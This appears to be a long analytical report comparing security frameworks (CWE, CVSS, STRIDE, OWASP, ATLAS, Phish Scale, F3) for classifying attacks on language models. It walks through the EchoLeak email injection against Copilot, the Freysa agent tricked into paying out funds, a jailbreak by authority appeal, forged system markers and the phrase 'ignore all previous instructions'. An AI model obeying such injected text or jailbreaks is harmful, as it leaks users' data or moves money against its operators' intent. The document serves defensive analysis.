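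The article also repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This would have stopped EchoLeak. An outsider can't read a company's files, so Copilot couldn't have read them either while handling the outsider's email, however innocent the email looked. But the rule has a considerable drawback, because an employee who asked Copilot to check a client's email against an internal contract would get no help.

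The rule would have blocked Freysa's payout, since no player had a right to the money. It would not stop the authority appeal, because the model uses no account or permission that the user lacks, unless its knowledge of chemistry counts as one. In McHugh's terms, the confused deputy idea covers misused access but not a bypassed refusal.

CWE already has an entry for confused deputies, called Unintended Proxy or Intermediary. But MITRE left it out in April 2026 when it selected 17 weaknesses for people who build AI products. A developer who relies on that selection will therefore miss the comparison David C recommends, but will find command injection, which David C warns against using as a comparison.

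### Where CWE puts prompt injection

Four of the 17 selected weaknesses are specific to AI. One of them, *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers prompt injection. MITRE added it to the list in November 2024 as a subtype of command injection. Neutralizing input normally means making special characters harmless. EchoLeak's email was ordinary office prose, so it is unclear what a program would have neutralized.

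The examples in the January 2026 version show when the approach works. In one, an application takes two CWE numbers and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker adds a command after the second number, and the fix is to accept only text in the format of a CWE number. This works only because the application never needed free text. In the other, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE adds an instruction to refuse requests for the token and calls the risk "significantly mitigated", but even a clear instruction can fail, as Freysa's did. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is much better.

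MITRE gives inconsistent advice on when to use CWE-1427. The entry warns that jailbreaks and indirect injection from untrusted sources might need a different entry, but MITRE doesn't name one. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, which covers failing to check a model's output, tells analysts to file most prompt injection under the older entry for command injection. GCVE's *CWE 1426* still reproduced that advice in July 2026, and MITRE didn't change either entry's mapping advice in October. Two careful analysts could therefore choose different entries and both cite MITRE. The public record for EchoLeak, published seven months after CWE-1427, uses an older injection entry.

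Few records use the new entry. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 in August, and vuln.today's page of the same title listed 17 in November. One of those 17 seems to be misfiled, since it describes an attacker swapping files in building-control software. Other records clearly describe semantic attacks. One, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response center, concerns an assistant that would reveal its hidden instructions if a user told it to ignore its rules.

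Because the labels are unreliable, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) presents a system of AI agents that sorts CVE records into attacks on models, problems in the AI supply chain, and flaws unrelated to AI.

### When a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

The CVE rules could count a jailbreak as a vulnerability. Their definition also covers behavior that violates "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer could declare its refusal rules to be such a policy. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, others should normally accept that. But the rules also exclude most ways of evading detection, unless the supplier claims that the product detects a specific pattern and it fails to do so. A company that promises only to make harmful answers less likely has not made that kind of claim.

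Even if jailbreaks qualified for CVE entries, counting them would be difficult. Two persuasive messages may look unrelated, but a single round of training might stop both from working, or only one. Under the CVE rules, two issues should get one number when it is unclear whether they have separate fixes. A model could then have a single entry for "jailbreaks" that stayed open for as long as anyone used the model.

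NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* opposes giving models CVE numbers. NVIDIA argues that when an attacker extracts training data through carefully chosen questions, the model is behaving as expected, and protection has to come from the system around it. The CVE Board's minutes record a similar view from its AI working group, that most issues arise in applications. This makes sense for agents, where an application can limit the damage, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that only produces text. The company running the chatbot can filter answers, but only the developer can retrain the model, which several companies may be using.

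Developers' rules mostly follow the same division. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. Its original 2023 bug bounty excluded jailbreaks with no further security impact, on the grounds that they aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, through separate programs, each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets answers to a whole set of dangerous questions. These programs supply a stated policy and a test that others can repeat, which the CVE rules need and an ordinary jailbreak lacks. The authority appeal would probably not win a reward, because it only modestly raises compliance on requests that models sometimes grant anyway.

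### STRIDE, the triad and harmful text

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly mean that secrets stay secret, data stays correct and systems stay usable. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by which of these properties they compromise and by whether they target the user, the model or a third party. It classifies prompt injection as an attack on the model's integrity, because the injection makes the model do things it wasn't intended to do.

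The authority appeal doesn't meet Derner and colleagues' definition of a loss of integrity, though that is the obvious category for it. They describe such a loss as data changing between sender and recipient without their knowledge. In the authority appeal, the model and the user each receive exactly what the other wrote. The target is also debatable, because the attack works on the model but anyone it harms will be a third party.

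STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft, sorts threats into six categories. An analyst diagrams how data moves through a system and marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. The analyst then looks for threats in each category.

| STRIDE category | Fit with the authority appeal |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: using a false identity | Weak. The scene includes a famous scientist, but the user doesn't claim to be one |
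| Tampering: changing data or code | Weak. The model and its instructions stay the same |
| Repudiation: denying an action | None |
| Information disclosure | Partial. The developer restricts the answer, but it isn't a secret |
| Denial of service | None |
| Elevation of privilege | Partial. The user gets a forbidden answer but no new permission |

Information disclosure and elevation of privilege are the main alternatives. Both describe the result, so they apply equally when the stranger in the control version gets an answer. Spoofing would distinguish the two versions, but only if we treat an openly fictional role as a false identity. Spoofing fits better when a user falsely says that a well-known AI developer has promised the model's help.

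Trust boundaries help more with EchoLeak. The email crosses one when it enters the company's mailbox, and an analyst could mark that boundary on a diagram. But once Copilot retrieves the email, the context window holds it alongside the company's files, and no boundary inside the model separates them. The diagram shows where to put a check before or after the model, which is also where David C would put one.

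Harmful text with no data breach fits under two CWE entries. MITRE includes output the designer wouldn't want, such as racial slurs, among the consequences of CWE-1427, but lists it under confidentiality, integrity and availability all at once. CWE-1426 is a better match. It covers products that fail to check a model's output against a "security, content, or privacy policy", so a chatbot that gives out drug recipes would qualify even if no secret leaked. It also points to filtering the answer as a defense. But MITRE discourages using CWE-1426 to label real vulnerabilities, partly because analysts often misinterpret it.

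### How EchoLeak got its score

CVSS uses the same triad. A scorer rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a flaw that harms none of them scores 0. An analyst who decides that the authority appeal harms none of the three must therefore score it 0, even if the model's answer helps someone make a dangerous drug.

EchoLeak exposed private data, so it was easier to score. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", under CVSS version 3.1. The score assumes that the attack was not complex, that the attacker needed no account, and that the victim didn't have to do anything. Two of those answers are open to question, since the attack needed the employee to ask Copilot something and Copilot to retrieve the email in response. Keeping Microsoft's other answers and changing these two gives the following results:

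| Attack complexity | User interaction | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 9.3 | Critical |
| Low | Required | 8.2 | High |
| High | None | 7.5 | High |
| High | Required | 6.9 | Medium |

Microsoft's answers are defensible, since employees normally use Copilot by asking it questions. CVSS 4.0 has a middle option, "passive" interaction, that seems to fit better. Still, a company that patches critical flaws before medium ones would treat the top and bottom rows very differently.

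None of the rows includes how often the attack works. In version 3.1, low complexity means an attacker can expect repeatable success. Version 4.0 lets a scorer note that an attack may take several attempts, but not how many. An attack that succeeds 2 percent of the time could get the same score as one that succeeds half the time.

### Attacks that succeed one time in fifty

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can easily try again. If each try has a 2 percent chance of success (p = 0.02) and the attacker makes 50 independent tries (k = 50), the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is about 64 percent. The attacker needs 35 tries for a better-than-even chance.

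The same arithmetic makes such attacks hard to confirm. If an engineer receives a report of an attack that works 2 percent of the time and tries it five times, there is a 90 percent chance that every attempt will fail. In CWE-1427, MITRE recommends running each test "several times" and testing again whenever the model changes. The engineer would need 149 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this attack succeed at least once.

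Real tries are rarely independent, and success rates often differ widely between situations. Suppose the attack works 4 percent of the time in half of all applications and never in the rest. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of a success in 50 tries against a randomly chosen application falls to about 44 percent. If the attack always works in 2 percent of applications and never in the others, repeating it doesn't help. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested a pattern like this.

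Attackers can also improve their chances by learning from refusals and changing their approach, as those in SEA did. Defenders can reduce those chances by blocking an account after a few suspicious messages. A message that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others, so the outcomes of attacks on 50 companies using the same assistant aren't independent. A useful record would include the success rate, the number of tries, the model version and whether the attacker could adapt.

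### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has been developing an alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). According to the online summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for how the agent is deployed, still on a scale of 0 to 10. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) lists autonomy, non-determinism, tool use and changing agent identities among the system's factors. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19. OWASP calls the document a "living framework" and expects to revise it.

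This corrects a weakness of CVSS. The same injected email does little harm through an assistant that only writes summaries and a lot through one that can send money, and AIVSS is designed to reflect that difference. It would suit Freysa, which was dangerous almost entirely because it could make payments without anyone's approval.

Non-determinism is of limited help as a factor because a defender needs to know how often a particular attack succeeds. That rate may be 2 percent for one agent and 60 percent for another, even if both are equally unpredictable in general. The named factors also describe the agent, not the message, so the scientist and the stranger would get the same score. Since AIVSS builds on CVSS, a scorer still has to decide whether harmful text damages confidentiality, integrity or availability before considering autonomy or tools.

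Scoring more factors also requires more judgments. Two disputed answers were enough to move EchoLeak from critical to medium, and AIVSS scorers must also judge an agent's autonomy. OWASP could measure how much these judgments affect scores by having several teams score the same attacks separately and comparing the results.

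## Frameworks for social engineering, influence operations and fraud

Weakness lists and severity scores were developed for faulty software, so they are little help in explaining why a deceptive message works. The frameworks used in staff phishing tests, social media takedowns of propaganda networks, and bank scam investigations do deal with deception, but they all assume a human victim. They apply fairly well to language models where they describe a message or limit what its reader can do, but poorly where they depend on how people think and learn.

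### Principles of persuasion and of scams

Researchers who study phishing often borrow Cialdini's principles of influence, which he based largely on observing salespeople. The computer scientist Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson, who recreated hundreds of cons for a British television series, based their own list on scams. Their seven principles are distraction, social compliance (people obey authority), herd (people relax when others take the same risk), dishonesty (a victim who meant to break the law won't go to the police), kindness, need and greed, and time pressure.

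A 2009 draft of the list included deception instead of kindness. According to the draft, practically all scams use deception, which makes it useless for telling one scam from another. But deception matters in the case of Freysa, the agent that a player tricked into paying out its prize pool.

| Principle | Winning message | Losing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Social compliance | Announces a session with administrator access | Some players posed as security auditors |
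| Need and greed | Offers $100 to the treasury the agent had to protect | None reported |
| Kindness | None | Perhaps the claim that paying out would build trust |
| Distraction, herd, dishonesty, time | None | None reported |
| Deception (2009 draft) | Says the approval function handles incoming money | The auditors' false identity |

ATLAS gives the winner and the supposed auditors the same labels. With the scam principles, an analyst can also record that the winner combined a claim of authority with an offer that seemed to serve the agent's instructions. A designer could use that to look for other requests that an agent might mistake for part of its job. But the redefined function, which contributed most to the attack's success, fits only the category that covers nearly every scam.

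Observers also described the winning message in different ways. PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say* quotes one person who thought the winner had simply asked the model to ignore all previous instructions. The article also cites the developer Jarrod Watts, who described three parts: the new session, the redefined function and the fake contribution. An analyst who relied on the first description would record an overt command and miss the rest.

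Some principles describe the attack text fairly well, but their explanation of why it works doesn't apply to a model. Time pressure works on people because they reason less when they hurry. A countdown in a prompt doesn't reduce a model's computing time, yet the countdown in the PNAS experiment still raised compliance somewhat. Under the dishonesty principle, human victims keep quiet out of shame or fear of prosecution. The EchoLeak email got a similar result from Copilot by including a line of text that stopped it from citing the email.

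### Ontologies of social engineering

In the October paper on hostile agents, Boots adapts several accounts of social engineering, including a taxonomy by Heartfield and Loukas and an ontology by Wang and colleagues, which formally describes the things involved in an attack and how they relate. The taxonomy divides an attack into orchestration (reaching the victim), exploitation (presenting the deception) and execution (what happens next). It also separates cosmetic deception, in which something looks genuine, from behavioral deception, in which it acts genuine. Boots warns that a disguise that fools a person may not have the same effect on an agent, which receives text and metadata instead of the page a person sees.

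The resulting record has six parts:

- the parties and how they came into contact
- what the sender misrepresented
- the social cue that might make the recipient comply
- the limit that the request would cross
- how the exchange developed
- the outcome and any defense

The part about limits is the most useful because it separates identity, evidence and permission. In one of Boots's examples, a hostile agent truthfully says it is a registered research service but argues that registration entitles it to approve publication. An identity check would pass this message because the false claim is about permission.

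The same distinction applies to Freysa. An identity check would have exposed the winner as a fake administrator, but another player could have tried to redefine the function without claiming to be an administrator. A permission check would have stopped either player. A defender can't tell from the label "direct prompt injection" which of these checks was missing.

### The Phish Scale and its two factors

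Companies that send fake phishing emails to their staff usually count how many people click. That number is hard to interpret on its own because some emails are much harder to spot than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate this difficulty. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to work out the rating from two factors.

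The first factor is the number of cues, or features that might give the email away. An email with few cues is harder to detect. There are 23 kinds of cue, including spelling mistakes, disguised links, missing logos, threats and urgency. The scorer counts every instance, so five spelling mistakes make five cues. Up to eight cues count as "few", nine to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many".

The second factor, premise alignment, is how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. The scorer gives each of five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points and calculates

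A = E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ − E₅.

The first four elements are how closely the email imitates a workplace process, how relevant it is to the recipients' jobs, how well it fits current events, and how much it makes people worry about not clicking. The fifth is relevant training or warnings, which the scorer subtracts because they help people notice the trick. The total runs from −8 to 32, where 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

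EchoLeak's rating depends on who reads the email. The attack didn't need the employee to open it, but they might have done so anyway. The scores below are only illustrative.

| | Employee reading the email | Copilot looking for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Many: unrelated headings, repeated instructions, a compliance notice | Few of the signs that the injection classifier looked for |
| Imitates a workplace process | 6 | 6 |
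| Relevant to the reader's task | 6 | 8 |
| Fits current events | 2 | 2 |
| Worry about not clicking | 0 | 0 |
| Training or warnings (subtracted) | 4 | 4 |
| Premise alignment | 10 (weak) | 12 (medium) |
| Detection difficulty | Least difficult | Very difficult |

The long list of office subjects accounts for much of the contrast. A person would probably find it strange for an outsider to cover so many unrelated subjects in one email, but each heading gave the email another chance to match an employee's question and reach Copilot's model.

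Small changes in judgment can change the result. If a scorer rated any of the employee's first four elements one step higher, the alignment would become medium and the email "moderately difficult". The cue list would also need replacing, since a missing logo has little effect on a program that reads text. McHugh sensibly connects premise alignment to the chance that an application retrieves the text, and cues to how well the attacker hides it, without adopting the scoring.

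Even without the numbers, the two factors add information that a technique label lacks. ATLAS has an entry for crafting content that an application will retrieve, but the label doesn't show how well the content matches what employees ask. A company could measure that by planting harmless emails with different numbers of headings and counting how often its assistant retrieves them.

### Influence campaigns

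DISARM, which is modeled on ATT&CK, is a catalog of methods for spreading disinformation. Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* describes version 1.6.1, which divides a campaign into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. The phases contain 16 tactics and 391 techniques and sub-techniques.

Debunk.org, which investigates disinformation, compares two of its cases. In one, a network of pro-Kremlin accounts on X changed names and kept operating after apparent suspensions. In the other, somebody posing as a journalist lured candidates in Lithuania's 2024 presidential election into interviews, which then appeared on YouTube dubbed into Lithuanian. The reports on the two cases share two codes, one for distorting facts and one for aiming content at a particular region. An analyst can count such overlaps across many cases without rereading the reports.

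The codes don't measure how many people a campaign reached or whether it changed their minds. Debunk.org also acknowledges that two analysts can file the same behavior under different techniques. It recommends recording the evidence for each code and the framework version, because codes disappear between versions. Both practices would be just as useful for incidents involving language models.

The parts of DISARM that describe an attacker's preparations apply best to attacks on language models. Someone who builds a fake website to mislead voters could build the same kind of site to plant instructions for an assistant. But in Debunk.org's examples, AI is a tool for writing and translating propaganda, not the target. Scale also matters less when the target is a model, because one poisoned page can be enough if the right assistant retrieves it, while a propagandist needs many people to see a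 post.

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes a broader kill chain based on cases that Meta's investigators handled, including espionage, scams and harassment. Hutchins also co-wrote the Lockheed Martin kill chain. The 2023 chain has ten phases and starts before reconnaissance, because an attacker usually needs accounts and an internet address before researching targets on social media. An operation may skip phases, and investigators record only what they can observe or show with high confidence.

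Nimmo and Hutchins say they optimized the chain for "human-on-human operations", though analysts can apply it to machines. EchoLeak would involve about six phases: acquiring an email account and a server, gathering information about Copilot, testing its defenses, evading detection, sending the email to a chosen target, and accessing the data. The persuasive wording has no phase of its own and would fall under "targeted engagement", whose examples, such as advertising and emailing, are ways to reach people.

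The phase for testing defenses is a good addition that the promptware kill chain lacks. Nimmo and Hutchins cite Russian military intelligence, which sent test phishing emails before its 2016 attack on the Clinton campaign. In attacks on a language model, this phase may be the most important and the hardest to see. An attacker with a copy of an open model can try thousands of wordings in private and send only the best one, so the defender has no record of the tests.

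### MITRE's fraud framework

MITRE (2026) puts banks' fraud losses at $13.7 billion for 2024. In April 2026, its Center for Threat-Informed Defense published the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), a matrix of fraud techniques for banks. Trifiletti explains in *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language* that banks' security teams look for technical signs of an attack, their fraud teams look at transactions, and the two use different terms. A payment by a deceived AI agent would concern both teams.

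*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) sets out four design principles. The bank must be able to see a technique's effects, the incident must include a cyber technique, each entry must describe something the fraudster does, and variations of one method become sub-techniques. The matrix has seven tactics, two of which, positioning and monetization, aren't in ATT&CK. Positioning means preparing an account or transaction after getting in, and monetization means turning stolen assets into usable money.

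F3 describes Freysa's payout better than ATLAS does in one respect. F3's execution tactic covers starting a fraudulent transaction as well as running malicious code, so an analyst doesn't have to treat an English message as code. The payout went straight to the player in cryptocurrency, so execution and monetization happened in a single step.

F3's entry for impersonation is also more specific than ATT&CK's. According to the security company Arsen, it has one sub-technique for posing as an account holder, mainly to deceive bank staff, and another for posing as a bank representative or government official to deceive customers. A bank's AI agent might believe a fake customer, or a customer's agent might believe a fake bank. The distinction helps in choosing a defense, because the bank can check its own records, while the customer's agent would have to contact the bank through an address it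 already had.

However, F3 files impersonation under Defense Evasion, so like ATT&CK it classifies the deception by how it helps the attacker avoid notice. Trifiletti reports that MITRE planned to add mitigations in the fall of 2026. Bergeron and colleagues already suggest some responses to fraud, including lower transaction limits, extra verification for large transfers, warnings to customers and staff training. The first two work just as well when an agent makes the payment, but warnings and training rely on the person who might be fooled being able to learn from them.

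### Where models differ from people

A company can test the same attack on a model a thousand times by starting it afresh for each run, but an employee sent the same phishing email repeatedly would remember it, so the test wouldn't be fair. Boots's October study used 1,260 episodes with one small open model. If an attack succeeds in 20 percent of 1,000 independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1000), or 2.5 percentage points. The Phish Scale estimates difficulty from an email's features, but with a model, a defender can often measure it directly, at least for the wordings and situations tested.

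Copies of a model also share weaknesses. Vörös, of the security company Sophos, points out in *Locking it down* that many organizations use the same few models with little customization, so an attacker can work out a jailbreak once and reuse it widely. He compares this to a rainbow table, a precomputed list that attackers use to recover stolen passwords from their scrambled form. Websites defend against such tables by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, and Vörös proposes a similar "salting" of models. Employees already differ from one another, and one who spots a phishing email can warn the rest. Phishing exercises count those reports as well as clicks, but an agent reports nothing unless its designers give it a way to.

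Some attacks that work on language models wouldn't persuade a person. McHugh's list of methods includes forged markers that make part of a message look like the start of a new conversation or a system instruction. These are a little like a fake police badge, so an analyst could perhaps classify them under social compliance. The list also includes strings of characters that a computer has optimized to change a model's output. These strings can look meaningless to a person, and no principle of persuasion or cue on the Phish Scale describes them.

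Awareness training has no direct counterpart for AI agents either. An employee who falls for a fake invoice may be more careful next week, but an agent has no record of its mistake unless the product stores one. The developer can retrain the model, which, unlike a staff course, changes every copy at once. A warning in the system prompt is the closest equivalent to a staff memo, and in the SEA experiments it worked far better against social pressure than against overt commands.

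### Treating an agent like a gullible employee

There is still a good argument for comparing agents with employees. Because any clerk can be fooled, banks limit how much a clerk can pay out and require a second person to approve large transfers. These controls work no matter what fooled the clerk, so they would also work when a meaningless string fools an agent.

The Boots framework draws on the same tradition, including least privilege (the rule that a program or person should have only the permissions a task requires) and FBI advice to confirm sensitive requests through a second channel. In the experiments, the gate that enforced permissions also recorded the requests it blocked. When such a gate blocks a request from an agent that an attack has fooled, the company avoids the loss and can learn of the attempt from the record.

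This is convincing for agents that move money or send files. For the authority appeal, a second party would have to review the chatbot's answers. A person would be too slow, so another program would have to do it.

The choice of the second party also needs more care than it would in a bank. Suppose a message fools each of two approvers with probability p, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The chance that it fools both is

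p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each of two approvers has a 10 percent chance of approving a bad payment and they err independently, both would approve it 1 percent of the time. If the approvers are two copies of one model reading the same message, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. That would raise the figure to 8.2 percent, so the second copy would add very little protection.

A separate approver can also fail if the attacker controls the messages between the approver and whoever needs the approval. In a con from the television series *The Real Hustle*, a woman delivering a parcel to a shop had the shop assistant phone the manager, who agreed to accept it. After the manager hung up, the woman kept talking into the phone as if he had also agreed to a £60 charge, and the assistant paid her from the till. An agent that summarizes a payment request for its supervisor could similarly pass on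 a false story. The supervisor should therefore check the amount and the recipient against the company's own records instead of relying on the agent's summary.

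## Coverage and mislabeling when schemes are compared

Frameworks written for AI systems, such as MITRE's ATLAS and those published by OWASP and NIST, should suit attacks on language models better than frameworks borrowed from phishing exercises or bank fraud. Researchers have started to compare the AI frameworks side by side and have found several problems. A scheme may have no category for an attack, several that fit equally well, or one clear label that leads the defender to the wrong fix. Adding a category helps only with the first problem, and the other two need different remedies.

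### What the current lists sort by

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. According to SC Media, prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and poisoned data or models. The sixth through tenth risks are unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as a system prompt, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which applications store text for searching), and improper handling of the model's output.

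The list mixes different kinds of categories. Prompt injection is a method, information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design mistake, such as giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. EchoLeak therefore counts as prompt injection and information disclosure, and probably also as improper output handling, because the data left through an image link that Copilot wrote. Freysa combines prompt injection with excessive agency.

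The authority appeal gets only the prompt injection label. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection as input from any user, malicious or not, that changes a model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend, so the control version gets the same label whenever it works.

Giving an attack several labels is fine in a list that tells developers what to worry about. It causes more trouble when people use the codes to label incidents, because each code is also a rank, and the ranks change between editions. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a guide to the new list by the security company Invicti, describes the latest changes in rank.

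| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |

An analyst who writes "LLM07" without a year could mean any of three unrelated problems.

OWASP also has a list for agents, released in December 2025 as the 2026 edition. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) names three of its entries: agent goal hijack, identity and privilege abuse, and unexpected code execution. Going by these names, the Freysa attack could be a goal hijack because the agent gave away the money it was guarding, or identity abuse because the winner posed as an administrator.

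NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities, according to Damianakis and Psounis. An objective might be to steal private data, and a capability might be the ability to query the model or to edit a document it will read. Both criteria separate Freysa from EchoLeak, because the Freysa player wanted money and could talk to the agent, while EchoLeak's attacker wanted data and could only send an email. They don't separate the scientist from the stranger, because the user wants the same recipe and has the same chat window in both versions.

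### Missing categories

The broadest comparison is a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one scheme to those of another. Damianakis and Psounis published it in October 2026 with PIAtlas, their taxonomy of how attack text is built. They looked for every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaks from 2022 to September 2026, then checked all 1,488 categories from 44 of these schemes against PIAtlas's six classes.

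Of the 1,488 categories, 779 (52 percent) describe at least in part how an attack is constructed. The other 709 describe other things, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery channel or the stage of the attack. Every scheme addresses construction to some extent, but no two divide it the same way. One scheme, from a 2023 hacking competition, lists 29 techniques, while another lists five. A third puts most handwritten attacks under a single heading, "manual template".

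The clearest gap is forged structure, meaning text that imitates a trusted part of the conversation, such as a fake system marker or an invented earlier turn in which the model agreed to help. Only eight of the 29 schemes in the main table have a category for this. ATLAS is one of them, but NIST and OWASP are not. Yet forged structure appeared in about three quarters of the attacks that Damianakis and Psounis sampled from a competition with live defenses.

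A program can sometimes remove forged markers before the model reads them, much as it would neutralize a stray quotation mark in a database query, but it can't do that to a false claim in ordinary prose. A defender who records both kinds of attack as "prompt injection" won't know how many the simpler fix would stop.

OWASP's entry for prompt injection also has a gap on persuasion. According to the crosswalk, it covers neither social engineering nor fictional frames, both of which NIST's report at least mentions. An analyst using only the OWASP entry might not think to record that a request was presented as coming from a famous scientist.

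Damianakis and Psounis did this sorting themselves, using their own taxonomy. They note that no category needed a seventh class, which they call evidence, not proof, that six are enough. The evidence is fairly weak, since they could have put any category that didn't fit among the 709 that describe something else. But they have released the whole crosswalk, so others can repeat the sorting and check whether they get similar numbers.

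Lists can also miss attacks that one agent makes on another. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes additions to OWASP's guidance for multi-agent systems. One covers an agent that biases others through its tone, confidence or emotional appeal and so gets past the standard checks. Boots's experiments, in which a hostile agent cited an earlier agreement, suggest that such a threat deserves an entry.

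Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure such gaps by scoring 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They grouped the threats into nine categories, such as memory poisoning and trust exploitation. Each framework got a score from 1 to 3 for each threat, and a score of 2 or more counted as coverage. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3 percent.

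But Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. If "coverage" means the same thing in both places, one of these statements must be wrong. A framework's overall coverage is a weighted average of its coverage in each category,

C = Σ nₖcₖ / Σ nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of threats in category k and cₖ is the share of them that the framework covers. If every cₖ were 50 percent or less, C could not be 65.3 percent.

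The most likely explanation is that the claim about categories uses a stricter standard. OWASP's guidance covered 126 of the 193 threats (65.3 percent) but got the top score, for full coverage, on only 28 (14.5 percent), so it could easily lack full coverage of most threats in every category. Its average score would be about 1.8, below the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues set as the expected minimum. Because the 65.3 percent includes partial coverage, a company can't assume that the leading framework fully covers two thirds of the threats.

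The way the researchers made their list of threats is a bigger problem. They gave a generative AI model detailed descriptions of multi-agent systems and asked it to find threats and explain how each differed from the risks that NIST and others had already documented for single models. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, and one certified professional did the first review. Requiring those differences is a sensible way to search for new threats, but it makes the list a biased test of existing frameworks because it favors threats they leave out.

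Some entries in the detailed catalog also seem out of place. One describes customer feedback scattered across the databases of several agents, which makes the service harder to improve but involves no attacker. Another describes DNS cache poisoning, an old attack on the system that translates internet names into addresses, which an AI framework has little reason to repeat. A low score may therefore mean that a framework has a gap, or only that the subject is outside its intended scope. Threats related to non-determinism had the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, 1.231, which could reflect either.

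### Categories that overlap

Shen and colleagues found overlap when they matched their list of 38 threats to OWASP's lists. Their threats concern the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. In one of them, the "rug pull", a tool behaves well until someone has approved it and then changes. The researchers found that this threat fits several entries in OWASP's list for agents but matches none of them precisely.

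Categories also overlap when they describe different parts of the same attack. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list indirect prompt injection separately from the manipulation of what an application retrieves, but note that the two overlap when the retrieved text contains instructions. The EchoLeak email did both, since its many headings got it retrieved and its instructions told Copilot what to do. Unless analysts can record both labels, they will leave out either how the email reached the model or what it did there.

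Forced choices like this can distort statistics, and they may have affected OWASP's latest ranking. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its classifiers then sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* says these data counted for about 25 percent of the final ranking and a community vote for the rest. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone.

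OWASP says fewer clean exploits reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard". That may well be true, but it makes the ranking hard to test, because a high count and a low count would both support putting prompt injection first.

Prompt injection may also look rarer than it is because the categories overlap. If an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a customer's file, the public record may describe only the leak. A classifier that had to choose one category would then count the incident as information disclosure. OWASP could check this by giving each incident one code for the method and another for the result.

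### Labels that lead to the wrong defense

A label can be easy to choose and still mislead, as an example from Shen and colleagues shows. Someone who publishes a malicious tool can put instructions in its description, which the model reads when it decides which tool to use. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so an analyst would have to call it a supply chain compromise. A defender who acted on that label might check that the tool came from its named publisher and had not been altered since. The tool would pass, because the publisher wrote the harmful description. Someone also has to check what the description tells the model to do.

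In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) makes a similar argument about OWASP's labels. Chu objects that lists of attack types leave out which part of a system is vulnerable and how long an attack takes to do harm. The survey instead divides an agent into seven layers.

| Layer | What it includes | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | Jailbreaks, backdoors from training |
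| Cognitive | The model's reasoning and plans | Hijacked planning |
| Memory | Stored notes and retrieved documents | Poisoned memory |
| Tool execution | Tool calls and their results | Indirect prompt injection |
| Coordination | Messages between agents | A jailbreak that spreads between agents |
| Ecosystem | Software packages, tool servers, model files | A malicious tool |
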